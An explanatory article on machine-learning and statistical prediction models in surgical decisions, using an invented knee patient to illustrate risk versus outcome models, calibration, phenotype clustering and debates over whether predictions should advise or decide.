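# Who decides on surgery when an AI model predicts the outcome

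## How the decision to operate is made and where a prediction enters it

Surgical prediction models estimate, before an operation, how a particular patient is likely to fare after it. Surgeons have used simple versions for decades, mostly to estimate the risk of death or a serious complication. Newer versions use machine learning, in which an algorithm searches the records of past patients for combinations of traits associated with good or bad results. Some of these models instead estimate whether the operation will reduce the patient's pain or improve joint function.

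Authors disagree about how much weight such a prediction should have. Many want it to inform the people who decide, while others would let it determine some decisions by itself. The disagreement is about decision autonomy, the authority to decide on surgery, whether held by the patient, the surgeon or an institution such as a hospital or an insurer.

### From referral to consent

The steps in the decision are easy to see in knee replacement because they stretch over months. The first is diagnosis. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. It advises doctors to diagnose osteoarthritis, the most common chronic joint disease, without a scan if the patient is 45 or over, has joint pain with activity, and has no more than half an hour of morning stiffness.

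The next step is to establish the indication, the medical reason to operate. NICE tells doctors to consider referral for joint replacement when symptoms substantially affect quality of life and when exercise, weight loss and pain relief have failed or do not suit the patient. The guideline does not specify how much pain is enough. *Which disease-related factors influence patients’ and physicians’ willingness to consider joint replacement*, a questionnaire survey, calls the right moment for the operation "not well defined" and gives this as the reason orthopaedic surgeons vary greatly in whom they operate on. NICE's committee calls for research into which signs show that a person would benefit from a new joint, with candidates including night pain, instability and numerical scores. A model that predicts who will do well therefore addresses a problem the committee considers unsolved.

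Fitness for surgery is a separate question of whether the patient's heart, lungs and general health can withstand the anaesthetic and the operation. Prediction has been used longest for this question. NICE says doctors should not refuse to refer people because of age, smoking, other illnesses or body weight, but should explain that the risks vary with these factors.

Alternatives to knee surgery include exercise, anti-inflammatory drugs and steroid injections, though NICE says the injections bring relief for only 2 to 10 weeks. Waiting is also an option, and *Adaptation and Implementation of a Shared Decision-Making Tool* points out that osteoarthritis does not necessarily get worse with time.

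The surgeon uses this information to make a recommendation. James Mooney, a neurosurgeon in Virginia, told the trade publication Becker's, in *The risk calculus behind saying yes to spine surgery*, that deciding whom to operate on is the hardest part of his work and matters far more to outcomes than a technically perfect operation. Two of his patients can have nearly identical scans but need different treatment, because one wants relief from pain in one spot and the other has a broader disability. Surgeons also disagree about the same patient. This is one spine surgeon's account, but it is consistent with the survey results on joints.

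Last, the patient consents or declines. Clinicians increasingly aim for shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together, using the evidence and the patient's values. They may use a decision aid, material or software that explains the options and helps the patient choose. *Current Status and Future Prospects for Shared Decision Making*, a review of 17 studies, found that the aids for knee replacement generally did not seem tailored to what patients need and prefer.

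A prediction can enter at almost any of these points. Alghoul, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum*, list selecting candidates for surgery, choosing the treatment and planning the operation among the decisions that AI might support beforehand. The evidence they reviewed is thin, since only 8 of their 55 sources were primary studies and the other 47 were reviews of various kinds.

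### Emergency, cancer and elective surgery

The decision follows the same steps for every operation, but some operations leave more room for choice than others. When an aneurysm of the main abdominal artery bursts, the surgeon has minutes or hours, and the patient will usually die without surgery and may be unable to speak. A prediction then bears mostly on whether the patient could survive the operation. Cancer surgery normally allows weeks to decide. Its aim is survival, other treatments may replace or accompany it, and it can do serious harm. *Predicting complications of major head and neck oncological surgery* (Vosler, Orsini and colleagues, 2018) covers operations that include removal of the larynx and removal of half the tongue. Some patients might reasonably refuse these even if refusing shortened their lives. Some cancer operations are also emergencies. *Single-Center External Validation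 and Calibration of the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Ergin, Ergin and colleagues, 2026) covers 198 people who needed emergency surgery for bowel cancer.

The risks of surgery differ widely between operations. *The Accuracy of the NSQIP Universal Surgical Risk Calculator*, by Cohen, Liu and colleagues, reports American hospital data for 2016 to 2020. In these data, 11.84% of patients died after open repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a group that includes both planned and emergency repairs. After the Whipple operation, which surgeons perform mainly for pancreatic cancer, 1.74% died and 27.79% had serious complications. After knee replacement, 0.11% died and 3.42% had serious complications.

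Knee replacement is elective, meaning that doctor and patient can plan it, postpone it or decide against it. It is a standard example of a preference-sensitive decision, a choice between medically reasonable options that depends on what the patient values. One person may accept months of recovery and a small risk of infection in order to walk without pain, while another with the same knee would rather manage with tablets and a stick. Yet *Launching a virtual decision lab* cites threefold differences in American rates of knee replacement between places, and *A randomized study of telephonic care support in populations at risk* reports that neither diagnosis nor patients' preferences can explain the geographical variation in joint and back surgery. Local habit probably explains a good part of it.

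Carol, an invented patient, is 66 and has advanced osteoarthritis in one knee. Exercise and anti-inflammatory tablets no longer give her enough relief, and she is considering a knee replacement. She has no serious heart or lung disease. In questionnaires before her appointment, she reported bad pain and poor function, and she scored 35 on the mental-health part of the VR-12, a general health survey. That score is poor. Cleveland Clinic's *Study Quantifies Link Between Mental Health and Outcome of Total Knee Arthroplasty* (2022) reports that patients who scored below 40 needed more care after the operation.

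### Risk models and outcome models

The simplest of the common tools, the ASA class, is hardly a model. Named after the American Society of Anesthesiologists, it is a grade that a clinician gives to a patient's general health, starting at 1 for a healthy person. *New Horizons of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Surgery* notes its "high degree of built-in subjectivity".

EuroSCORE II, which estimates the chance of death after heart surgery, is a proper statistical model. Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012), in *EuroSCORE II*, built it from 22,381 operations in 43 countries, using logistic regression:

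predicted mortality = e^(β₀ + Σ βᵢXᵢ) / (1 + e^(β₀ + Σ βᵢXᵢ))

Each Xᵢ is a risk factor, such as age or poor kidney function, and each βᵢ is its fixed weight. The constant β₀ is about −5.32, so the predicted risk is roughly 0.5% when every factor is zero, and each factor present changes that risk according to its weight. Anyone can read the weights and see why a patient's predicted risk is high.

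The third tool, the ACS NSQIP calculator from the American College of Surgeons' National Surgical Quality Improvement Program, covers far more operations. A surgeon enters 20 facts about the patient and a code for the operation, and the calculator returns the chances of death, pneumonia, readmission and other events. It draws on more than 5 million operations in 874 hospitals, according to the College's *About the ACS Risk Calculator*. The ASA class is one of the 20 facts and, according to *Risk Assessment*, substantially affects the result, so two clinicians who grade Carol differently will show her different percentages.

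This calculator used to run on logistic regression too. It now runs on gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. With this method, the effect of one trait can depend on the others without anyone writing that into the formula beforehand. Diabetes, for example, might matter a great deal in one operation and little in another. However, no short list of weights can explain the prediction. Little has changed for surgeons who use the calculator, and an "old risk score" and an "AI model" differ less than the names suggest.

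A more important distinction is between risk models and outcome models. Risk models, including EuroSCORE II and the NSQIP calculator, estimate the chance of harm from an operation, such as death or a complication. Outcome models estimate how a patient will fare after the operation, for instance the chance of less pain. They may estimate the chance of an improvement at least as large as the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change in a symptom score that patients notice as worthwhile. The NSQIP calculator cannot make this kind of prediction for Carol. The American College of Surgeons' *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the program behind it collects complications only for the first 30 days, when most people are still recovering from a knee replacement.

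Predictions of risk and of outcome can differ for the same patient. Cleveland Clinic's *Patient-Reported Data Can Help Predict Outcome of Total Knee Arthroplasty* (2022) describes a study of more than 5,000 knee replacements that sorted patients into phenotypes, groups that share a pattern of measurable traits. Among patients who, like Carol, had reported worse pain, function and mental health before surgery, 22.7% called the state of their knee "not acceptable" a year later, compared with 10.9% of those who had started with better scores. But the study found no link between answers to the same questionnaires and readmission within 90 days or another operation within the year. A risk model could therefore rate Carol as low-risk while an outcome model rated her as more likely to be dissatisfied with her knee.

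The 22.7% figure given to Carol is a phenotype-based prediction, an estimate of her outcome based on what happened to earlier patients of the same phenotype. It also means that about three in four people with her pattern found the result acceptable. The benefit of surgery is the difference between a patient's expected outcome with the operation and without it. Working that out would also require knowing how these patients would have fared without surgery, which the figure doesn't include.

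### What makes a prediction accurate

Researchers mostly report two measures of accuracy. One is the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives five patients a 70%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 10% chance of a complication, and the patients at 70% and 40% go on to have one. Pairing each of these two with each of the three who had none makes six pairs. The model gave the higher figure to the patient who had the complication in every pair except that of 40% and 50%, so the AUROC is five out of six, or 0.83.

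Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The five predictions add up to two expected complications, and two occurred, so the model is right on average. Halving every prediction would keep the patients in the same order, so the AUROC would not change. But the predictions would then add up to only one expected complication, and patients would be told, on average, half their true risk.

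Something similar happened in heart surgery, but in the other direction. When Nashef and colleagues applied the original logistic EuroSCORE to operations from 2010, it predicted that 7.57% of patients would die, but only 3.9% did, because surgery had become safer since the model's data were collected. The model's ability to rank patients by risk had held up, with an AUROC of around 0.75 to 0.8. A new version predicted 3.95% mortality in its test group, where 4.18% died. The EuroSCORE team says this version now needs recalibration too, and is developing a third.

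Calibration arguably matters more than ranking to a patient deciding on surgery, because she hears a percentage, not a rank. A higher AUROC may also change very little. Cohen and colleagues found that the universal NSQIP calculator ranked patients better than models they had trained on single types of operation, with an average AUROC of 0.698 against 0.679, and judged the clinical impact "likely to be negligible".

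### Five degrees of influence

The same predicted percentage can influence the decision to operate to very different degrees, depending on the rules for using it. A five-step scale, from weakest to strongest influence, helps to distinguish these uses.

1. The prediction informs. Surgeon and patient see the estimate, and no advice comes with it. The American College of Surgeons offers its calculator for this purpose. A randomised trial listed in Arthritis Foundation's *Improving Total Knee Arthroplasty Dissatisfaction Through a Personalized Approach* does the same with an outcome model, using it to set patients' expectations before a knee replacement.
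2. The prediction recommends. Software turns the estimate into advice that people can ignore. Mooney is helping to develop a platform for spine patients that, as Becker's reports, should one day estimate how likely it is that surgery is appropriate. That is advice in all but name.
3. The prediction sets the default. Something happens automatically unless a person steps in. A hospital could, for example, book physiotherapy for every knee patient with a predicted chance of improvement under 50%, and let the surgeon overrule the booking.
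4. The prediction controls access. Patients below a cut-off do not reach the surgeon. The nearest real case involves a symptom score, which measures how bad a joint is now and forecasts nothing: Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that some local health-service purchasers in England insisted on an Oxford hip or knee score before referral. NICE's *Quality statement 8* describes scoring for eligibility as widespread and says that patients should not lose a referral because they have not met particular requirements.
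5. The prediction decides. A hospital's software would put Carol on the operating list or turn her down, and neither she nor the surgeon could reverse it. This example is hypothetical, and Alghoul and colleagues hold that the ethical and regulatory requirements of surgery forbid handing responsibility for a decision to an algorithm.

The first two steps are advisory use, in which people see the prediction and are free to set it aside. The last three are directive use, in which the prediction sets the default, controls access to surgery or settles the choice. Step 3 counts as directive even though the surgeon can still say no, because the prediction is followed unless someone acts against it. Directive use also needs a decision threshold, the predicted probability above which someone judges operating worthwhile. A threshold can separate patients even when the data cannot distinguish between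 them. Mooney warns of "false precision" when 51% looks meaningfully different from 48%. With a threshold of 50%, the patient at 51% would see the surgeon about an operation and the patient at 48% would get physiotherapy.

### Three views of who should decide

On one view, predictions should only advise the surgeon, who has examined the knee, knows what the model left out and is responsible for the result. Hassan and Zarif (2026), in *Beyond EuroSCORE II*, want the output of AI in heart and chest surgery to be "advisory rather than determinative", with the final decision under a clinician's oversight. Carol's surgeon would look at the 22.7%, perhaps ask about her mood, and recommend what seemed best.

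A second view is that predictions should direct some decisions, because surgeons' decisions vary. If Carol's chance of an operation depends on which clinic she happens to visit, leaving the decision to the surgeon's judgement is not neutral. A well-tested rule might treat her more fairly and make better use of scarce operating time.

The third would leave the weighing to Carol. A model can estimate how likely she is to be in pain next year, but it is for her to say how much that pain matters compared with the recovery and the risk. On this view, a surgeon who turns her down because of a 22.7% chance of disappointment oversteps just as a computer would if it made that decision.

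The three views make different factual assumptions about whether a predicted outcome shows who benefits from surgery, whether models judge surgical patients better than surgeons do, and whether people choose differently, or fare better, after seeing a prediction. Their other disagreements are about authority: what Carol must know about a model before her consent counts, who is responsible for a misleading prediction, and whether an insurer may refuse to pay based on a prediction.

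## How phenotype-based prediction works

To make phenotype-based predictions, researchers sort past patients into groups, then calculate what percentage of each group did well or badly. The sorting involves many choices, and two reasonable sets of choices can produce very different percentages for the same patient.

Researchers can define a phenotype by a rule, such as a mental-health score below 40, or by clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar patients without being given the groups in advance. *Novel Preoperative Risk Stratification Using Digital Phenotyping Applying a Scalable Machine-Learning Approach* (Laferrière-Langlois, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) applied clustering to the records of 7,251 adults at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The patients had undergone laminectomy (removal of bone from the spine to free the nerves), colectomy (removal of some or all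 of the colon) or chest surgery, and the study built separate phenotypes for each operation.

### Choosing variables and measuring similarity

UCLA's surgical database holds more than 4,000 variables. Three clinicians on the team chose 77 that doctors know before surgery and that might affect recovery, such as weight, diabetes and blood-test results. They left out race and ethnicity for fear of perpetuating inequities. The team then kept only the variables that correlated with at least one of five bad outcomes: death in hospital, death within 30 days, a second operation within 30 days, admission to intensive care, and an unusually long stay. Clustering algorithms typically give all variables equal weight, so eye colour, if included, could count as much as diabetes. The team also removed near-duplicates, which left 33 to 36 variables for each operation.

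This selection affects how far to trust the results. The bad outcomes helped determine which variables the clustering algorithm received, although the algorithm never received the outcomes themselves and, according to the paper, they were used only to check the phenotypes. *Phénotypage du patient chirurgical et prédiction de trajectoire post-opératoire par apprentissage machine* (Laferrière-Langlois, 2022), a Montréal master's thesis on the same data, describes selecting the variables before setting aside the later patients for testing. The test patients' outcomes therefore had some influence on the phenotypes, which may have made the method look slightly better than it would in new patients.

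The team then cleaned the data, treating impossible readings, such as a blood pressure of 0, as missing and filling the gaps with estimates from each patient's other values. But the absence of a value can be informative. *Phenotype clustering in health care* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022), a review for clinicians, notes that a patient may have no bilirubin result because no doctor suspected liver trouble. Recorded values can mislead too. Laferrière-Langlois cites a comparison of three databases covering the same patients, in which the share with diabetes was 29.1%, 37.1% and 65.5%. Such disagreement is worrying for a method that may use diabetes to define a group. In the UCLA chest-surgery data, for example, every patient in one phenotype had diabetes.

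The algorithm also needs a measure of how alike two patients are. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points when each variable is an axis:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₚ − bₚ)²]

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two patients' values for the first variable, and p is the number of variables. Units can distort the distance. In an example from Loftus and colleagues, creatinine levels of 1.0 and 4.0 mean very different kidney function, whereas platelet counts of 101 and 104 mean practically the same thing. Both pairs differ by 3, so they contribute equally to the raw distance. Rescaling each variable to run from 0 to 1 changes the creatinine difference to 0.50 and the platelet difference to 0.01.

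Many medical facts are categories, which have no natural distance between them. One option is to turn each category into a column of zeros and ones. Another is Gower distance, which can combine variables such as age and sex by scoring the difference on each from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible) and averaging the scores. For purely categorical data, k-modes groups patients whose categories match.

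### Forming the groups

The UCLA team used a version of k-means, a popular clustering method. It looks for the division of patients into k groups that makes this total as small as possible:

J = Σₖ Σ₍ᵢ ᵢₙ ₖ₎ ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²

Here xᵢ is the values of patient i, and μₖ is the centre of group k, the average of its members. J adds up every patient's squared distance from the centre of their own group. The algorithm picks one patient per group at random as the first centres and assigns every patient to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving.

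For example, the algorithm might sort six invented patients, with mental-health scores of 30, 34, 38, 50, 54 and 58, into two groups, starting with random centres at 30 and 34. The patient who scored 30 starts alone, and the other five join the group centred on 34. Their average is 46.8, so the second centre moves there. The patients who scored 34 and 38 are now closer to 30 than to 46.8, so they switch groups. The centres move to 34 and 54, nobody switches again, and the algorithm stops. J has fallen from 428.8 to 64. Carol, who scored 35, would join the lower group.

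With real data, k-means can produce different groups depending on its random starting point. The UCLA team used consensus k-means, which repeats the procedure from different starting points. They ran it ten times. The method records how often each pair of patients lands in the same group, then groups patients who usually land together.

K-means assigns each patient to exactly one group. Latent class analysis and related methods suppose instead that patients belong to hidden classes, each with its own typical pattern. In one class, for example, the average age might be 72 and 70% might have diabetes. Because each variable can follow its own kind of distribution, models of this family can handle numbers and categories together. The algorithm estimates the size and pattern of every class, and then the probability that a patient with traits x belongs to class k:

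P(k | x) = πₖ fₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ fⱼ(x)

In this formula, πₖ is the share of all patients in class k, and fₖ(x) is how common traits x are within that class. Suppose one class holds 75% of patients and another 25%, and Carol's traits are four times as common in the smaller class. Her probability of belonging to the smaller class is (0.25 × 4) / (0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1), or 57%. If her record lists her only as a member of that class, it omits the 43% chance that she belongs to the other.

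Analysts don't know beforehand how many groups to ask for, so they try several numbers and compare the results. The silhouette score measures how much closer patients are to their own group than to the nearest other group. The Bayesian information criterion, used with latent classes, weighs a model's fit to the data against its complexity. The UCLA team combined several such measures with clinical judgement and settled on three phenotypes per operation.

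Good scores do not prove that the groups exist in nature. Loftus and colleagues contrast apples and oranges, which anyone would separate, with a pizza, which has no natural pieces but can always be sliced. In either case, k-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests.

### From groups to predicted risks

Researchers next describe each group by its typical traits. Laferrière-Langlois and colleagues named theirs alpha, beta and gamma, from lowest to highest risk. Among colectomy patients, the alphas were mostly younger, healthier people having planned surgery. The betas were older than the alphas (73 against 58), and 91% had signs of heart failure in their records. Most gammas had unplanned operations, typically after a week in hospital. The laminectomy groups were less intuitive. The alphas were older than the betas (69 against 44) and more often had respiratory disease, but they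 had less pain and shorter operations.

To test whether the phenotypes predicted outcomes, the team held out 2,770 patients from the most recent years. Consensus k-means has no simple rule for placing new patients, so the team trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to recognise the phenotypes from patients' traits. The forest assigned each held-out patient to a phenotype, and the team then counted the patients' outcomes.

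| Phenotype | Patients | Died in hospital | Died within 30 days | Unusually long stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 2,039 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Beta | 429 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 22.1% |
| Gamma | 302 | 7.3% | 6.0% | 25.8% |

The phenotype alone predicted hospital death about as well as the ASA class, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.84. Combining them raised it to 0.91. They probably complement each other because ASA class 3 is so crowded. It included 1,684 of the held-out patients, and the phenotypes placed 75% of those in the low-risk group. The gain is impressive for such a crude tool, but the percentages in the table imply only about three dozen hospital deaths, all within one health system. For repeat operations, both scored around 0.6, not much better than guessing.

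About 9% of the earlier laminectomy patients were gammas, but the forest assigned none of the later ones to that group. The authors attribute this to surgeons no longer doing this elective operation on very ill people during the COVID-19 pandemic, and report that none of the later patients had any comorbidities (other illnesses). That is hard to reconcile with the respiratory disease they found in 41% of the laminectomy alphas, so a change in record-keeping may have contributed.

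The paper suggests that a hospital could assign a phenotype before anyone decides on surgery, "potentially influencing the surgeon's and the patient's choice to proceed". But many of the features that separate its groups, such as urgency, expected length of surgery and days spent waiting in hospital, describe an operation that is already planned. A similar system for knees would probably place Carol, who is at home and considering an elective operation, in the large low-risk group with most other people in her position. The system would also be a risk model rather than an outcome model.

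### Coarse and fine groups

Suppose a hospital builds phenotypes for pain relief. It sorts its past knee-replacement patients by age, weight, X-ray and walking ability, and Carol's phenotype contains 400 of them. A year after surgery, 272 had clearly improved, so her surgeon tells her she has a 68% chance of clear improvement.

The hospital formed the groups without considering mental health. Of the 400 patients in Carol's group, 300 had good mental-health scores, and 240 of these improved (80%). The other 100 had poor scores, and only 32 of them improved (32%). Carol's score of 35 is poor, so 32% is a better estimate for her. The 68% is the correct average, since 272 of the 400 improved, but it is a bad estimate for nearly everyone in the group. If the hospital operated only on patients with more than a 50% chance of improving, Carol would qualify under the 68% estimate but not the 32% one.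 These invented numbers exaggerate the difference, since most of Cleveland Clinic's real patients with Carol's pattern found the result acceptable.

The finer figure is less precise because it comes from fewer people. A standard approximation for the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

If 68% of 400 patients improved, the margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the range is 63% to 73%. If 32% of 100 patients improved, the margin is 9.1 points and the range is 23% to 41%. Splitting the group again by age and sex might leave 25 patients like Carol. If 8 of them had improved, the rate would still be 32%, but the range would be 14% to 50%. With five patients, one bad result would lower the rate by 20 points.

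Splitting by mental health is worthwhile because a 48-point gap would hardly ever arise by chance in groups of this size. Most splits are less clear-cut. With 30 variables to choose from, an analyst can nearly always find some small subgroup in which patients like Carol did unusually well or badly, and much of that difference will be due to chance. And since all 400 patients had the operation, even a perfect subgroup would not show how much surgery helped.

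### Digital twins, supervised models and SHAP clusters

Instead of using fixed groups, software can build a group around each patient. For instance, it can find the 100 past patients most similar to Carol and report how they fared. Developers sometimes call this composite her "digital twin", although the term also covers simulations of organs or whole bodies. K-means might place Carol at the edge of a group whose typical member is quite unlike her, whereas this method always places her in the middle. But it requires the same decisions about variables and scaling, and the number of neighbours again affects precision. Twenty close matches give an imprecise percentage, while 400 looser ones give a more precise percentage about people less like her. A patient with a rare combination of illnesses may have no close matches at all. Researchers have tested a digital-twin tool in a trial with knee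 patients. Laferrière-Langlois and colleagues suggest also using matching to connect new patients with similar earlier ones, who could offer mentoring and support.

In supervised models, the researcher chooses an outcome and the algorithm learns how patients' traits relate to it, without sorting patients into groups. EuroSCORE II and the NSQIP calculator both work this way. A supervised model could learn from all 400 knee patients how much a poor mental-health score lowers the chance of improvement, then combine that with what it has learned about age and weight. It would not need many patients exactly like Carol, but it would have to assume some regularity in how these traits act together.

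A model that predicts outcomes directly must be trained for each one, whereas researchers can form phenotypes once and then count any outcome within them. Laferrière-Langlois and colleagues think their phenotypes could in theory predict anaemia or readmission too, though they have not tested this. They also value the description that comes with a phenotype. A clinician can picture an older patient with heart failure who is having planned surgery more easily than a risk of 2.3% alone.

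In the thesis, Laferrière-Langlois compared the phenotypes directly with supervised models trained on the same UCLA data for each operation and outcome. The supervised models averaged an AUROC of 0.91 for hospital death and 0.99 for intensive care in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on four-fifths of the earlier patients and tests it on the remaining fifth. On patients from later years, the best AUROC of any supervised model was 0.74 and the best F1 score was 0.25. The F1 score combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of complications it catches, so a model scores 0.25 if one in five of its alarms is correct and it catches one in three complications. The phenotypes, which had an AUROC of 0.85 for hospital death, did much better on the later patients.

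The thesis attributes the fall at least partly to the rarity of the outcomes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Laferrière-Langlois and colleagues found that the outcomes were about equally common in the earlier and later patients. More likely, the supervised models had learned details of the earlier patients that did not hold for the later ones, and the three broad groups relied on fewer such details. This is not enough to conclude that clustering predicts better in general, since the original EuroSCORE, a supervised model, kept its ability to rank heart patients long after its makers had collected the data.

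A model can also combine the two approaches. *Phenotypic Clustering of Patients With Newly Diagnosed Coronary Artery Disease* followed patients for a median of 6.8 years. Adding the phenotype to a model that already included clinical and scan results raised its C-statistic, a measure similar to the AUROC but for events over time, by 0.04. The individual measurements evidently already contained most of the predictive information.

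In *Clustering of Disease Trajectories with Explainable Machine Learning*, Zheng, Schürch and colleagues (2024) combined the approaches differently to study delirium, a sudden confusion that often follows surgery in older people. They trained a supervised model to predict delirium, then calculated SHAP values, which split each prediction into contributions from each variable. If the average predicted risk is 20% and one patient's is 35%, her values might be +10 points for age, +8 for poor self-care and −3 for good kidney function, which add up to the 15-point difference. Finally, they clustered patients by these contributions. Two people with the same 35% risk can then belong to different phenotypes because different things put them at risk, and they might need different help.

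The study tested the idea on 3,000 simulated patients, some of whom had one of three built-in types of delirium. Clustering the raw variables failed to find the types, but clustering the SHAP values recovered them. The SHAP values of real intensive-care patients aged 65 or over also formed distinct clusters. Whether these are real types of delirium is unknown, and the paper acknowledges that clusters can be compared with the truth only in simulated data. The underlying model also predicted delirium only modestly well. The best AUROC was 0.743 using information from during and after the operation, and 0.721 using information from before surgery alone. SHAP values show what a model relied on, which may not be what causes delirium. Tree-based models like this one can also create some of the clusters themselves, because they split patients at cut-offs and give those on either side noticeably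 different SHAP values.

### Phenotypes in heart surgery

Heart specialists have also asked whether phenotypes can show which patients should have an operation. This method, called phenomapping, has attracted interest for ischemic cardiomyopathy, in which narrowed arteries have damaged the heart muscle. Surgeons can restore the blood supply, usually with a bypass, but the operation is risky and does not help everyone.

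Cleveland Clinic researchers clustered 787 such patients into three groups, mainly by scarring and changes in the heart's shape on magnetic resonance imaging. Surgery to restore blood flow or repair a leaking valve was associated with longer survival only in the third group, whose hearts had the largest scars. Deborah Kwon, who led the study, had expected patients with more living heart muscle to benefit most. But doctors had chosen who got surgery, so the operated and unoperated patients in each group may have differed in ways that the scans did not capture. Kwon wants a randomised trial before anyone selects patients for surgery this way.

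Satish, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *Phenomapping the Response of Patients With Ischemic Cardiomyopathy With Reduced Ejection Fraction*, used data from a trial that randomly assigned 1,212 patients to bypass surgery plus drugs or to drugs alone and followed them for a median of 9.8 years. They derived phenotypes from 58 variables in 753 of the patients, using a method related to latent class analysis, and checked them in the other 459. They chose four phenotypes based on the Bayesian information criterion. After adjustment for age, heart function and other factors, patients in the highest-risk phenotype died at twice the rate of those in the lowest-risk one. But the researchers found no evidence that the effect of surgery on survival or hospital admissions differed between phenotypes.

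These results do not flatly contradict each other. The Cleveland groups reflect scarring on scans, while kidney function and the heart's ability to fill with blood mattered most in the trial. The trial analysis could also have missed a moderate difference, since its smallest group had only 65 patients. Still, the randomised evidence deserves more weight. A phenotype can separate high-risk from low-risk patients very well without helping to decide which of them should have surgery, and the trial does not support using these four phenotypes to choose patients for a bypass.

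### Diseases or conveniences

If phenotypes are real kinds of patient, other researchers should find the same ones when they cluster other patients. The UCLA study could not test this fully because its random forest could only assign later patients to the phenotypes it had learned, so it could not show whether they formed different groups. Satish and colleagues went further and found that four groups also fitted their second set of patients best. But both sets came from the same trial, and researchers at Cleveland Clinic had found three groups in the same disease.

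*Unsupervised phenotypic clustering of cardiac MRI data reveals distinct subgroups* describes two earlier studies that each found three phenotypes in another form of heart failure. Agreement on the number is encouraging, but the groups themselves may differ between the studies. Geography can also affect the results. In the trial that Satish and colleagues analysed, 73.5% of one phenotype came from Europe and 60.3% of another from the Asia-Pacific region. Race was one of the clustering variables, and some differences that look biological may instead reflect local differences in treatment or in who joined the trial.

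The best evidence for recurring phenotypes comes from intensive care. Loftus and colleagues describe analyses of several trials in acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, in which researchers consistently found one group with strong inflammation and another with less inflammation and a better outlook. These groups have a plausible biological basis and may respond differently to treatment. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, researchers found four phenotypes and simulated an earlier trial with different mixes of them. The treatment had appeared to have no benefit overall. In the simulations, it had a 35% chance of helping if all the patients had the mildest phenotype, and a more than 60% chance of doing harm if they all had any one of the other three. Such a simulation can suggest a new trial but cannot replace one.

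The UCLA phenotypes look more like convenient groupings than diseases. The gamma group in colectomy and chest surgery consists largely of people who needed an unplanned operation after days in hospital, which describes their circumstances more than any disease. A convenient grouping can still be useful, as age bands are to doctors. But a hospital that uses one needs to show that the grouping improves patients' care, because the hospital cannot claim to have discovered what is wrong with them.

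Lewandrowski, Pumberger and colleagues argue in *Operational phenotyping for chronic low back pain*, a July 2026 review, that a phenotype is ready for use only when it changes what clinicians do. Each phenotype must link a few easily collected facts to a decision, a course of treatment and a result that the clinic measures. They would start with written rules and add predictive models only once the clinic reliably follows its pathways and records outcomes.

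The basic version starts with five items: warning signs of serious disease, a brief nerve examination, the duration of pain and earlier treatment, a disability score, and a check for distress or other complications in the patient's life. The results determine whether most patients go to supported self-care, physiotherapy or a programme involving several specialties. Anyone with signs of infection, cancer or worsening nerve damage gets priority. In one example, a patient with a disability score of 44%, a strong fear of movement and poor sleep begins physiotherapy with psychological support. Four weeks later the score has improved by only 4 points, short of the 10 suggested as a sign of response, so the patient moves to a more intensive pain programme. A scan is postponed unless new nerve symptoms appear.

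For surgery, the rules determine only whether a patient should see a surgeon. Lewandrowski and colleagues call this referral "entry into shared decision-making" and say that prediction tools can inform the conversation but should not act as a "rigid gatekeeper". However, their suggested criteria for referral include an adequate course of non-surgical treatment, except in urgent cases. A clinic that enforced these criteria would still be controlling access to the surgeon, but based on past treatment and present symptoms rather than a forecast. Lewandrowski and colleagues describe their thresholds as examples for testing and concede that many of the pathways are "partly evidence-informed rather than evidence-proven".

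## The case for predictions that only advise the surgeon

Many surgeons would let predictions inform the decision to operate but not control it, the same role Lewandrowski and colleagues give them in referral. These surgeons do not claim to predict outcomes especially well themselves. Alpesh Patel, an orthopaedic spine surgeon at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, said in August 2026 that his profession is "probably not as good as we think we are" at telling who will improve. In the Becker's article *Why more data isn't solving spine's hardest decision*, he puts some of the blame on scans, because surgeons spend a lot of time measuring the angles of the spine, which he believes account for a fairly small part of how a patient feels afterwards.

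Patel would have software examine an operation the surgeon is already considering and show its likely intended effects, its possible unintended effects, and what the model cannot predict. He compares this to a weekly meeting where Northwestern's spine surgeons review one another's fusions, operations that join vertebrae together. They first ask whether the procedure is right for the patient. If someone proposes a limited fusion for a patient with a larger deformity, a colleague may point out a problem it could cause later or suggest an alternative. The comparison is attractive but imperfect, because a percentage alone doesn't include the reasons a colleague could give for an objection.

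James Mooney, the Virginia neurosurgeon, uses scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, to illustrate his point about near-identical scans. A patient with a marked curve may mainly want relief from pain in one leg, and a small operation might be enough, even if a surgeon could correct the whole deformity. The scan does not show which problem troubles the patient most. Mooney wants much better predictions, but he told Becker's that the surgeon should interpret the numbers and the patient should decide which risks and outcomes matter.

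His warning about false precision also counts against automatic rules. If the 51% and 48% in his example came from separate groups of past patients, each group would need about 2,100 people for the gap to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. With smaller groups, a surgeon could reasonably treat the two patients alike, but a fixed threshold between 48% and 51% would prevent that.

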